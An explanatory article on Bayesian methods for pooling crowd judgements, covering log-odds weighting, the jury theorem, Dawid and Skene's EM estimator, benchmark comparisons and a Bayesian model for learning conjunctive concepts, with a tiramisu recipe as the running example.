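# Learning concepts and preferences from crowd judgements with Bayesian models

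## How Bayesian pooling of answers works

Bayesian pooling combines the answers of many people, any of whom may be wrong, into a probability for each possible answer. It is commonly used in crowdsourcing, where a problem is split into small questions and put to a large group, usually of people with no special training. Their answers conflict, so the method weighs each one by how likely that person was to give it if it were true, compared with how likely if it were false. Researchers have applied much the same arithmetic to plain facts, the definitions of concepts and people's preferences, though the result means something different in each case.

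Suppose someone wants to make tiramisu without a recipe and can only ask strangers online whether it needs eggs, coffee or cream. Some of the strangers will be wrong. Viappiani, Zilles and colleagues (2011) built a model for this kind of situation in *Learning Complex Concepts Using Crowdsourcing*. A workshop version of the paper, *A Bayesian Concept Learning Approach to Crowdsourcing*, points out that the cook doesn't have to learn every correct recipe, only one that works.

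In this model, a *feature* is one yes/no property of a recipe, such as whether it contains eggs. A *configuration* is a complete candidate recipe, with every feature set to yes or no. The *concept* is the rule that determines which configurations qualify, in this case those that yield tiramisu. A *judge* is a person who answers questions about the concept. The 2011 paper calls judges "experts", though some of them have little expertise.

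The cook doesn't know the concept, and so holds a *belief*, a probability for each concept that might be the true one. The belief before anyone has answered is the *prior*. To learn from an answer the cook also needs a *response model*, the probability of each answer given the truth and the kind of judge who answers. A well-informed judge might say "yes" nine times in ten when tiramisu does need eggs, while somebody who guesses will say it five times in ten whatever the truth. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the belief after the answer:

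$$P(c\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(e\mid c')\,P(c')}$$

Here $c$ is a possible concept and $e$ is the answer. The numerator multiplies the prior by the response model, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A concept's probability rises if the answer is more likely under that concept than on average across the possible concepts. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next answer.

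### One question, three judges

A single yes/no question keeps the algebra short. Let $H$ be the claim that tiramisu needs eggs. Write Bayes' rule once for $H$ and once for its negation, divide the first by the second, and the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

A probability divided by its complement is the *odds*, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. In the equation, the odds after the answer equal the odds before it times a factor that depends only on how well the answer fits each of the two possibilities. Statisticians now call this factor the Bayes factor. I. J. Good recounts in *Weight of Evidence* that Alan Turing used it for codebreaking in 1941 without mentioning Bayes. Turing answered "I suppose so" when Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

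Suppose a judge has accuracy $p$, meaning that the judge answers correctly with probability $p$ whether $H$ is true or false. The judge then says "yes" with probability $p$ if $H$ is true and $1-p$ if $H$ is false. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of $H$ by $p/(1-p)$, and a "no" divides them by the same number.

The factors from several judges multiply if the judges err independently, meaning that once the truth is known, one judge's answer gives no information about another's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

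$$\log\frac{P(H\mid \text{answers})}{P(\neg H\mid \text{answers})}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\sum_{i\text{ says yes}}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\sum_{i\text{ says no}}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

To pool the answers to one question, the cook adds each judge's weight, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for a "yes" and subtracts it for a "no". Good states the general principle as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

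The cook starts with no opinion on whether tiramisu needs eggs, so the prior odds are 1. A judge of accuracy 0.9 says that it does, and two judges of accuracy 0.6 say that it doesn't. The first answer multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1=9$. Each of the other two divides them by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, or by 2.25 together. The final odds are $9/2.25=4$, so the probability that tiramisu needs eggs is 0.8, even though most of the judges said it doesn't.

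The prior can affect the result as much as a judge's answer. A cook who starts out thinking it only 20% likely that tiramisu needs eggs has prior odds of 1/4, and the same three answers raise those odds to exactly 1, a probability of 50%.

How the weight grows with accuracy is easier to see in numbers (natural logarithms):

| Accuracy $p$ | Factor $p/(1-p)$ | Weight of one answer | Average push towards the truth |
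|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 4.50 |

A judge who guesses has weight zero, so the cook can ignore the answer. A judge who is right less than half the time has negative weight. Someone who is wrong nine times in ten is as useful as someone who is right nine times in ten, as long as the cook knows this and reverses each answer.

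The last column is the weight times $2p-1$, since a judge's answer counts toward the truth with probability $p$ and against it with probability $1-p$. This column helps in choosing whom to ask. Six judges of accuracy 0.6 who all say "no" outweigh one judge of accuracy 0.9 who says "yes", though five would not. But six such judges will seldom all agree, so on average it takes about 22 of them to supply as much evidence as the one good judge.

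Real judges are often better at recognising one answer than the other, and the same derivation applies to them. For example, a cautious cook might say "yes" to an ingredient nine times in ten when the cake needs it and five times in ten when it doesn't. A "yes" from this cook multiplies the odds that the cake needs the ingredient by $0.9/0.5=1.8$, while a "no" divides them by $0.5/0.1=5$. If the cook said "yes" nine times in ten whether or not the cake needed the ingredient, neither answer would change the odds.

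### Why these weights are the best ones

The economists Nitzan and Paroush derived this weighting as a rule for committees in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples was a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may differ in how well they judge how to reach it. If the accuracies are known, the errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, no other rule for combining the votes is wrong less often.

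Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof that the weighted vote is optimal. Every pattern of right and wrong answers among the judges has a mirror image, in which everyone who was right is wrong and everyone who was wrong is right. If the truth is "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, both patterns produce the same votes. The votes alone therefore can't distinguish the two patterns, and the best anyone can do is bet on the more probable one. The ratio of the first pattern's probability to its mirror image's is the product of $p_i/(1-p_i)$ over the judges who were right in the first pattern, divided by the same product over those who were wrong. The weighted sum is the logarithm of this ratio, so its sign shows which pattern is more probable.

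In the tiramisu case, the weighted rule always sides with the judge of accuracy 0.9, because the other two together can't outweigh that judge's answer. The rule is therefore right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the best judge alone. The whole gap of 10.8 points comes from cases like the worked example, where the two weak judges agree with each other against the strong one.

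The weak judges affect how sure the cook should be, even though they never change the decision. The probability that the good judge is right is about 0.95 when both weak judges agree with the good judge, 0.9 when they split, and 0.8 when both disagree. The cook can use this probability to decide whether to ask a fourth person.

### Majority vote and the jury theorem

Majority vote is the special case of Bayesian pooling in which the prior odds are even and every judge is assumed to have the same accuracy, above one half. The judges' weights are then equal, so the pooled sum is a positive constant times the difference between the "yes" and "no" counts, and its sign matches the majority answer.

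The two rules can agree even when the weights differ. With three judges, majority vote stays optimal until one judge's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. If two judges are each right 60% of the time, this happens once the third is right more than about 69% of the time.

The best-known result about majority votes is much older than the weighted rule. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form for a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. It has two premises:

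- **Competence.** Every judge is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** Whether one judge is right makes no difference to the probability that another is right.

These imply that the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of judges and approaches 1 as the number grows without limit.

The first conclusion can be shown by adding two judges to an odd-sized group. They can change the outcome only if the majority led by one vote and both new judges side with the minority. This corrects a wrong majority more often than it overturns a right one, in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large enough group settles near $p$, which is more than half. With $p=0.6$, three judges reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, 11 judges about 75%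 and 101 judges about 98%.

Those success rates apply before anyone has seen the votes, and the probability that a particular majority is right can differ from them. If the 101 judges split 51 to 50, the pooling rule cancels 50 votes on each side, which leaves odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.6 that the majority is right, the same as for one judge alone. A vote of ten to nothing gives odds of about 58 and a probability above 0.98. When judges are equally accurate, the probability depends on the margin in votes, not on the size of the crowd or the percentage in the majority.

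When judges differ in accuracy, their average accuracy is a poor guide to how often the majority will be correct. Three judges who are each right two times in three reach a correct majority in 20 cases out of 27. If two judges are always right and one is always wrong, the average is the same but the majority is always correct. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that identifies the group with the best chance of a correct majority for a given average. It also warns against reading such results as evidence that variety itself helps. The mixed group does better because an unequal group with the same average must contain some members who are better than average, and their votes decide the outcome.

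Condorcet's premise that jurors judge independently can fail even among jurors who have never met. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, that guilt may be easier to recognise than innocence, or the other way round. If so, learning that one juror was right makes it more likely that the case was easy, and hence that the others were right too. The remedy is to require independence only with the truth held fixed. Among guilty defendants, and separately among innocent ones, one juror's success then gives no information about another's. Bayesian pooling assumes this conditional independence, so it can handle the cautious cook who is better at recognising a necessary ingredient than an unnecessary one. It still assumes that the judges' errors are not linked in any other way.

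### Conditions that real crowds do not meet

Nitzan and Paroush, in *The significance of independent decisions*, list the assumptions behind the log-odds weights: the judges have known abilities and identical preferences, and they vote independently on two symmetric alternatives. Symmetry is easier to deal with than the other assumptions, because a prior can account for a lack of it and, as Berend and Kontorovich remark, one can easily estimate from data how often each answer is correct.

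Identical preferences represent a single right answer that everyone is trying to find. There is such an answer, or nearly one, to whether tiramisu needs eggs, but not to whether it is nicer with rum. Two people can disagree about the rum without either being mistaken, so an accuracy of 0.9 has no clear meaning for that question. The wording of a question can determine which kind it is. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union, which is a question about preference, with asking whether membership is "better for the UK". The latter is at least presented as having a correct answer, though some critics doubt that political questions ever have one.

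Judges' answers are not independent whenever the judges draw on a common source. If ten people of accuracy 0.6 all say "no" to eggs because they read the same blog post, the formula counts one piece of evidence ten times. If the judge of accuracy 0.9 says "yes", the formula gives a probability of about 0.14 that the cake needs eggs, when the correct figure is 0.86.

The cook does not know how accurate the judges are. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that the log-odds rule is optimal provided that it uses the judges' true accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when these are unknown, no decision rule is best across all the accuracies the judges might have. In the worked example, if the judge whom the cook took to be right nine times in ten is in fact right only six times in ten, the same three answers give odds of $1.5/2.25$ for that judge's answer. This is a probability of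 0.4, so the majority is more likely to be right.

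## Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

Calculating the log-odds weights requires each judge's accuracy. A cook who knew the right answers to some of the questions could estimate it from the share each judge got right, and crowdsourcing projects sometimes include such "gold questions" for this purpose. Without an answer key, the cook has only a record of which judges agree with each other. Under the right assumptions, that record is enough to estimate both the answers and the accuracies.

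The standard method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patients' records when nobody knows the correct entries.

### The model

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) describes Dawid and Skene's model as a two-step random process. First, each *item*, meaning a question that several judges answer, gets a true label, drawn according to how common each label is. Each judge then gives an answer, with probabilities that depend on no feature of the item except its true label. We observe only the answers.

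The response model for one judge is a table called a *confusion matrix*. It has a row for each possible truth and a column for each possible answer. For the cautious cook, who is better at recognising necessary ingredients, it looks like this:

| Truth | Answers "no" | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needed | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to one, so a matrix for $K$ possible answers has $K(K-1)$ free numbers. That is two for a yes/no question but 90 for sorting songs into ten genres. The usual simplification gives each judge a single accuracy $p$, which is the same whatever the true answer is. This one-accuracy model doesn't fit the cautious cook, but it is much easier to analyse, and most of the theory below concerns it.

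### Why agreement carries information

Two judges agree on a yes/no item when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the probability of agreement is $a_{AB}=p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, which rearranges to

$$2a_{AB}-1=(2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$$

One pair of judges supplies one equation with two unknowns, so two judges alone can't reveal how accurate either of them is. A third judge brings the count to three equations and three unknowns, and then

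$$(2p_A-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}$$

Suppose that over a long list of items A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. The right-hand side is $0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$. Its positive square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, without using an answer key. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimator by Bonald and Combes that works from triplets of judges in this way.

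### Likelihood and the two steps

Dawid and Skene's own approach uses all the answers at once. It looks for the accuracies that make the observed answers most probable. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if judge $i$ says "yes" to item $j$ and 0 if the judge says "no". In the one-accuracy model, with "yes" and "no" equally common, the probability of all the answers is

$$P(X\mid p)=\prod_j\left(\tfrac12\prod_i p_i^{x_{ij}}(1-p_i)^{1-x_{ij}}+\tfrac12\prod_i (1-p_i)^{x_{ij}}p_i^{1-x_{ij}}\right)$$

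Each item contributes a sum of two terms, because its true label could be "yes" or "no". Multiplying these sums across items gives an expression that is hard to maximise directly. If we knew the labels, we could calculate each $p_i$ as the fraction of the $m$ items that judge $i$ labelled correctly, and we could use Bayes' rule to infer the labels if we knew the accuracies. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) alternates between these two easy problems.

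The E-step takes the current accuracies and pools the answers to each item into a probability $q_j$ that the true label is "yes":

$$q_j=\frac{\prod_i p_i^{x_{ij}}(1-p_i)^{1-x_{ij}}}{\prod_i p_i^{x_{ij}}(1-p_i)^{1-x_{ij}}+\prod_i (1-p_i)^{x_{ij}}p_i^{1-x_{ij}}}$$

The M-step then uses these probabilities as a provisional answer key and marks every judge against it, with part marks where the key is unsure:

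$$p_i=\frac1m\sum_j\big[q_jx_{ij}+(1-q_j)(1-x_{ij})\big]$$

With full confusion matrices, the M-step does the same thing row by row. For the "needed" row, it weights each item by the probability that the ingredient is needed and computes the weighted shares of "yes" and "no" answers.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, which is why Dawid and Skene could call it a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates. But the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may miss the highest one because the peak it reaches depends on where it starts. A common starting point is the majority vote.

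### One round by hand

Judges A, B and C each answer five questions about tiramisu. A and B give the same answer every time, and C agrees with them twice. A and B are the majority on every question, so their answers become the first provisional key. A and B score five out of five against this key and C scores two, which gives accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.4.

An estimated accuracy of 1 gives a judge's answers infinite weight, so the next E-step assigns A and B's answers a probability of exactly 1, and the next M-step returns 1, 1 and 0.4 again. Even a hundred more judges who contradicted A and B could not change the labels. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, point out that an estimate of 0 or 1 can trap EM in a poor solution. They propose restricting every estimate to the range from $\lambda$ to $1-\lambda$ for some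 small $\lambda$, and mention a prior on each judge's accuracy as an alternative.

A Beta distribution is the natural prior here. A Beta(2,2) prior favours accuracies near one half, and it changes the posterior mean as if every judge had given two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The estimated accuracy is then 7/9 for A and B, and 4/9 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
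| Estimate with Beta(2,2) prior | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Weight of one answer | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.22 |

In the next E-step, A and B's answer has a probability of 0.94 on the three questions where C disagreed with them and 0.91 on the two where C agreed. C's agreement makes an answer less probable because C's estimated accuracy is below one half. If the cook keeps repeating the steps, A and B's estimated accuracies fall and settle at about 0.68, with C's at about 0.45.

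### Averaging over the accuracies

Two right answers out of five is weak evidence that C does worse than chance, because a judge with accuracy 0.6 would get two or fewer right about a third of the time. EM still uses a single estimate of C's accuracy in the next step, as if it were certain.

A fully Bayesian method puts a belief on the accuracies as well as on the labels, and averages over everything the accuracies might be. For any complete set of labels $y$, let $k_i$ be the number of judge $i$'s answers that match it, and let $f$ be the prior density for an accuracy. Then

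$$P(y\mid X)\propto\prod_i\int_0^1 p^{k_i}(1-p)^{m-k_i}f(p)\,dp$$

Kim and Ghahramani published this kind of model in 2012 under the name *Bayesian classifier combination*. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019), Kim and Ghahramani put a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta to more than two answers, on the entries of each confusion matrix and integrated the matrices out. The number of possible label sets doubles with each yes/no item, so for real data they used random sampling instead of summing over every set.

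Raykar and colleagues introduced a partly Bayesian method in 2010. *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, 2022) describes it as a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's method, with two numbers for each judge, one for how well the judge recognises a true "yes" and one for a true "no". But Li and colleagues group it with Dawid and Skene's original method, because it still makes a single best estimate of each judge's reliability before inferring the labels.

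Five yes/no questions allow only 32 sets of labels, so we can sum over all of them exactly. With the Beta(2,2) prior, this gives every label a probability of exactly one half. The apparent certainty disappears because of a symmetry that EM's starting point had hidden.

### The mirror solution

If we swap every "yes" and "no" label in a solution and replace every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$, the probability of the observed answers stays the same, because the two terms for each item in the likelihood change places. A judge who was right 90% of the time under the original labels is wrong 90% of the time under the reversed ones. In the example, accuracies of 0, 0 and 0.6 explain the answers exactly as well as 1, 1 and 0.4. The same ambiguity appears in the agreement equations, where the negative root gives A an accuracy of 0.1.

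More answers cannot separate the two solutions, so identifying the judges' accuracies requires an assumption about the judges. Gao and Zhou assume that the crowd's average accuracy is above one half by a small margin, and they pick whichever solution satisfies this. Individual judges may still be worse than chance. Li and colleagues propose a stricter model in which no judge's accuracy is below one half. They argue that judges below this level are rare on crowdsourcing platforms, which filter workers by their past record.

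Starting EM from the majority vote implicitly makes the same kind of assumption. If most of the crowd has the order of the mirror wrong, for example because of a common misconception about the recipe, EM will tend to settle on the wrong solution and assign high accuracies to the people who hold that misconception.

A prior can also express the assumption, provided that it isn't symmetric. Beta(2,2) is symmetric, so the full calculation splits its probability evenly between each solution and its mirror. Beta(4,2) has a mean of two thirds, and with that prior the full calculation gives A and B's answer a probability of 0.80 where C disagrees and 0.89 where C agrees. EM-style rounds that plug in the average accuracies under the same prior end at 0.91 and 0.94. These figures are higher because a single estimate of A and B's accuracy leaves out the chance that both are poor judges who happened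 to agree. With thousands of answers from each judge, the two methods would give nearly the same probabilities.

### A guarantee and its conditions

For decades Dawid and Skene's estimator had a good record in practice and little theory behind it. Gao and Zhou proved an error bound for the one-accuracy model, using EM with capped estimates and a special starting point. With $n$ judges, the average error in the label probabilities is at most

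$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,n\,\max\{\bar\nu,\,D\}\right)$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Rounding each label probability to "yes" or "no" at most doubles the error.

The exponent contains two summaries of the crowd. The first, $\bar\nu$, is the average of $(2p_i-1)^2$ over the judges, which is 1 if every judge is perfect and 0 if every judge guesses. The second is $D=(2\bar\mu-1)\log\frac{\bar\mu}{1-\bar\mu}$, the "average push towards the truth" of a judge with accuracy $\bar\mu$. Here $\bar\mu$ is the crowd's average accuracy after reversing the answers of any judge whose accuracy is below one half and applying the cap.

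In a uniform crowd, $D$ is larger than $\bar\nu$. If everyone is right 80% of the time, $\bar\nu$ is 0.36 and $D$ is 0.83. In a mixed crowd, $\bar\nu$ can be larger. If ten judges in a hundred have accuracy 0.9 and the rest guess, $\bar\nu$ is 0.064 and $D$ is only 0.013, because averaging the accuracies first dilutes the contribution of the ten good judges. Gao and Zhou also show that no method can improve on this exponent by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The constants are loose. Where $\bar\nu$ determines the exponent, it is $\tfrac12n\bar\nu$ in the guarantee and $6n\bar\nu$ in the limit on what any method could achieve.

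The theorem assumes that every judge answers every item, that errors are independent, and that the number of items $m$ lies between $n^2\log m$ and $e^n$. It also requires $\bar\nu$ to be at least $(\log m+\log n)/n$, so the crowd can't be too weak for its size. Finally, "yes" and "no" must be unequally common, because the starting point estimates each judge's accuracy from their share of "yes" answers. If 80% of the true labels are "yes", a judge of accuracy 0.9 says "yes" 74% of the time and a guesser 50%. If half the labels are "yes", every judge says "yes" half the time, so the share doesn't indicate accuracy.

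Most real projects are far too small to meet these conditions. With 100 judges who are each right 80% of the time, no value of $\lambda$ is allowed until there are nearly 1.9 million items. The theorem is best used to understand how the error shrinks as the crowd grows, not to decide how many judges to hire.

### When the weights help and when they hurt

Gao and Zhou compare Dawid and Skene's method with majority vote in two artificial crowds. In the first, a few experts are always right and all the other judges guess. The accuracy of majority vote depends on how the number of experts compares with the square root of the number of judges, because random guessing typically leaves one answer ahead by about that many votes. With 100 experts among 10,000 judges, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items. With ten experts, it is wrong on about 46%, little better than a coin toss. Given enough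 items, Dawid and Skene's method can find the experts because they agree with one another far more often than guessers do. Its error still falls exponentially as the number of experts grows.

The second crowd breaks the model's assumptions because each judge's accuracy depends on the kind of item. Half the judges are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. About $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ items are rare. The method still estimates a single accuracy for each judge, almost entirely from the common items. It then gives nearly all the weight to the specialists in common items, even on the rare items, where they are guessing.

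In an example with 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, and 100 judges, a vote weighted by overall accuracy gets about half of the rare items wrong. Majority vote gets fewer than one in a thousand of them wrong, because the 50 judges who know about rare items outweigh the random votes of the 50 who don't. The weighted vote's mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but they all fall on rare items, and hiring more judges of the same two kinds doesn't help. The overall error rate therefore understates the problem for people who care mostly about rare cases, as doctors often do.

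A model could in principle learn a type for each judge along with a type for each item. Gao and Zhou left open whether such a model has any guarantee.

### Results on real crowds

Majority vote is hard to beat partly because it is often already the best rule available. Purificato and colleagues considered an odd number of judges who all share one error rate $\rho$ below one half. They showed that majority vote matches the optimal rule on every item exactly when the share of items whose true label is "yes" lies between $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Even a one-vote majority multiplies the odds in favour of the winning label by $(1-\rho)/\rho$, so only prior odds against that label greater than this ratio could overturn it. For judges who err 30% of the time, majority vote is optimal if between 30% and 70% of the true labels are "yes".

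They tested this on 500 film reviews with 20 answers each. One rule treated all judges alike, using their pooled error rates measured against the correct labels. It gave the same answers as majority vote, and both were right on 94.2% of the reviews. On a larger set of reviews with about five answers each, majority vote scored 88.7% and the pooled rule 89.1%. The method of Li and colleagues, which gives each judge a separate weight, reached 91.7% without using any correct labels, so most of the gain on that set came from weighting judges separately.

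Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running nine existing methods and their own on 19 real datasets, 16 of which had at least five answers per item. On average, seven of the nine existing methods scored slightly higher than majority vote. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that most models do worse than majority vote on such data.

| Method | What it estimates | Mean accuracy |
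|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing about the judges | 81.96% |
| ZenCrowd | One accuracy per judge | 82.94% |
| GLAD | One ability per judge, one difficulty per item | 83.05% |
| Dawid and Skene | A confusion matrix per judge | 83.09% |
| Raykar and colleagues | The same, with priors | 83.38% |
| Kim and Ghahramani | The same, averaged over the matrices | 83.52% |
| Li and colleagues (better setting) | One reliability per judge, with a prior | 83.52% |

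The advantage was also uneven across datasets. Among the existing methods, only GLAD beat majority vote at the 5% significance level, and the new method did so at 2.5%. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eleven variants. Estimating reliability gained about a point on average, but the gain on any particular dataset was hard to predict.

Confusion matrices did well where judges treated the classes very differently, as in one task that asked whether a photograph contained a duck. They did badly where there was too little data to estimate them. In the music dataset, 44 judges sorted songs into ten genres and gave an average of 67 answers each, fewer than the 90 free parameters in each judge's matrix. Zhang also notes that Dawid and Skene's model sometimes performs worse than the simpler ZenCrowd on real data. A prior helps here, as it did with judge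 C, by keeping the estimate for a judge with little data near a sensible default.

A newer benchmark gives much the same picture. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, used six datasets with independent correct labels:

| Dataset | Judges | Answers per item | Mean accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
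| Look-alike animals | 20 | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| Music genres | 44 | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| Textual entailment | 164 | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | 203 | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10H) | 2,571 | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10N) | 747 | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

With 51 answers per photograph, any other method could improve on majority vote by less than one percentage point. The look-alike animals leave far more room for improvement, and Dawid and Skene's model did well on them because judges confuse particular pairs of species.

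Wullschleger and colleagues focused mainly on item response models, which come from exam theory. In the simplest of these, the probability of a right answer depends on the judge's ability minus the item's difficulty. This removes Dawid and Skene's assumption that a judge finds all items of a class equally easy. Item response models scored best on four of the six datasets, again by small margins.

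Their other experiment tested more directly whether reliable judges can be found without an answer key. They fitted each item response model twice, once with the correct labels and once without. The two sets of ability estimates correlated strongly on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which had only three answers per photograph. Estimates of item difficulty were less dependable. So even where weighting judges by reliability hardly improves the labels, the ability estimates can still help in deciding whom to ask again.

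Simulations tend to show larger gains than these. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more labels than majority vote from simulated crowds of three, five or seven judges per item. The gain fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the judges who were deliberately wrong. But the simulated judges erred independently and at fixed rates, as the method assumes. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) collected answers from 67 real workers and found that they confused particular classes with each other. Simulated workers whose errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes made labelling look cheaper than it was.

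Some of the worst results for Dawid and Skene's method come from pooling the answers of AI agents, which *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) did on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.500 and majority vote 0.624. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they scored 0.551 and 0.650. The two methods were about equal on the other benchmarks. A likely cause is that the agents made the same mistakes, which the method treats as a sign of accuracy. Consistent with this, versions of the paper's own method that corrected for dependence between agents scored between 0.713 and 0.751 on MMLU, but they didn't beat majority vote on TruthfulQA.

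## Learning a concept with many parts from a crowd

The methods above treat each item as a separate question, and answers about one item help with another only by showing which judges are reliable. But some concepts have many parts that must all be right, such as the ingredients of tiramisu. Viappiani and colleagues designed their 2011 model for such concepts. It assigns probabilities to whole recipes while learning which judges to trust. It extends an earlier model, by two of the same researchers, that learned a concept from a single user.

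### Required, forbidden or irrelevant

The model assumes that the concept is a *conjunction*, a list of conditions that must all hold, so each feature is required, forbidden or irrelevant. Suppose the features are eggs, coffee, cream, rum and gelatine. In this example, tiramisu must contain the first three, must not contain gelatine, and may contain rum. Two of the 32 possible recipes satisfy this concept, one with rum and one without.

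Three states for each of $n$ features give $3^n$ concepts. That is 243 for five features, 59,049 for ten and about $2\times10^{14}$ for thirty. Conjunctions are still a tiny fraction of all possible rules. If a rule can accept or reject each of the 32 recipes separately, there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, more than four billion.

### Asking about one ingredient or the whole recipe

A *literal query* asks about one feature, as in "Are eggs needed for tiramisu?", and the judge answers that the feature is required, forbidden or irrelevant. A *membership query* shows the judge a whole configuration and asks whether it is a valid recipe. Viappiani and colleagues use only literal queries, because a membership query requires the judge to check every feature, which they consider too demanding for a crowd.

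The cook also learns more from literal queries at the start. If all three states are equally likely for each of five features, any given recipe is valid with probability $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%. A membership query will therefore probably get a "no", which doesn't show which ingredient was at fault. A truthful answer to a membership query carries 0.56 bits on average, compared with 1.58 bits for a literal query. With thirty features, a recipe picked at random would be valid about once in 190,000 tries.

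Literal queries also avoid the word "and", which people might misread. For example, someone might think "recipes with eggs and coffee" includes recipes with only one of them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports an experiment on this risk. People compared pairs of rules, and one group also answered questions that checked whether they understood "and" correctly.

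Labels on whole cases are still useful for items such as photographs, which people can judge at a glance but would struggle to break down into features. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) trains a classifier from such labels, assuming that each worker flips the correct label with a fixed probability, which can differ between workers.

### Judges with their own version of the recipe

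Each judge in the 2011 model has a *judge type*, and judges of the same type share one response model. The simulations use two types, knowledgeable and ignorant, but the model allows any number. Each judge answers from a *subjective concept*, a personal version of the recipe that depends on the true concept and the judge's type. A knowledgeable judge's version mostly matches the true recipe, while an ignorant judge's version is unrelated to it.

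A judge who wrongly believes that tiramisu contains gelatine will therefore say so every time, and the cook learns nothing new by asking again. The simulations also assume that a judge's errors on different features are independent once the true concept and the judge's type are fixed. For example, a knowledgeable judge who is wrong about gelatine is no more likely than any other knowledgeable judge to be wrong about rum.

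Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate confusion matrix for each judge. Here the cook fixes one matrix per type in advance and only has to learn which one applies to each judge. This is much easier when most judges answer only one or two questions. It also rules out the mirror solution, because the cook sets the matrix for knowledgeable judges so that they are usually right. However, the cook's matrices have to describe the crowd correctly.

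### One answer, worked through

In the simulations of Viappiani and colleagues, a knowledgeable judge reports the true state of a feature 70% of the time and is more likely to call a required feature irrelevant than forbidden. The exact split of the errors in this table is an illustration:

| True state | Says "required" | Says "irrelevant" | Says "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
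| Irrelevant | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Forbidden | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

An ignorant judge gives each answer with probability 1/3, whatever the truth.

The cook starts by thinking that eggs are equally likely to be required, irrelevant or forbidden, and asks a judge who has a 0.2 chance of being knowledgeable. The judge says "required". The probability of this answer averages over the two types:

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{says required}\mid\text{required})&=0.2\times0.70+0.8\times\tfrac13=0.407\\P(\text{says required}\mid\text{irrelevant})&=0.2\times0.15+0.8\times\tfrac13=0.297\\P(\text{says required}\mid\text{forbidden})&=0.2\times0.10+0.8\times\tfrac13=0.287\end{aligned}$$

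The prior is even, so the cook only has to divide each number by their sum, 0.99. The probability that eggs are required rises from 33% to 41%, and the probabilities of the other two states fall to 30% and 29%. If the cook had known that the judge was knowledgeable, the same answer would have raised the probability that eggs are required to 74%.

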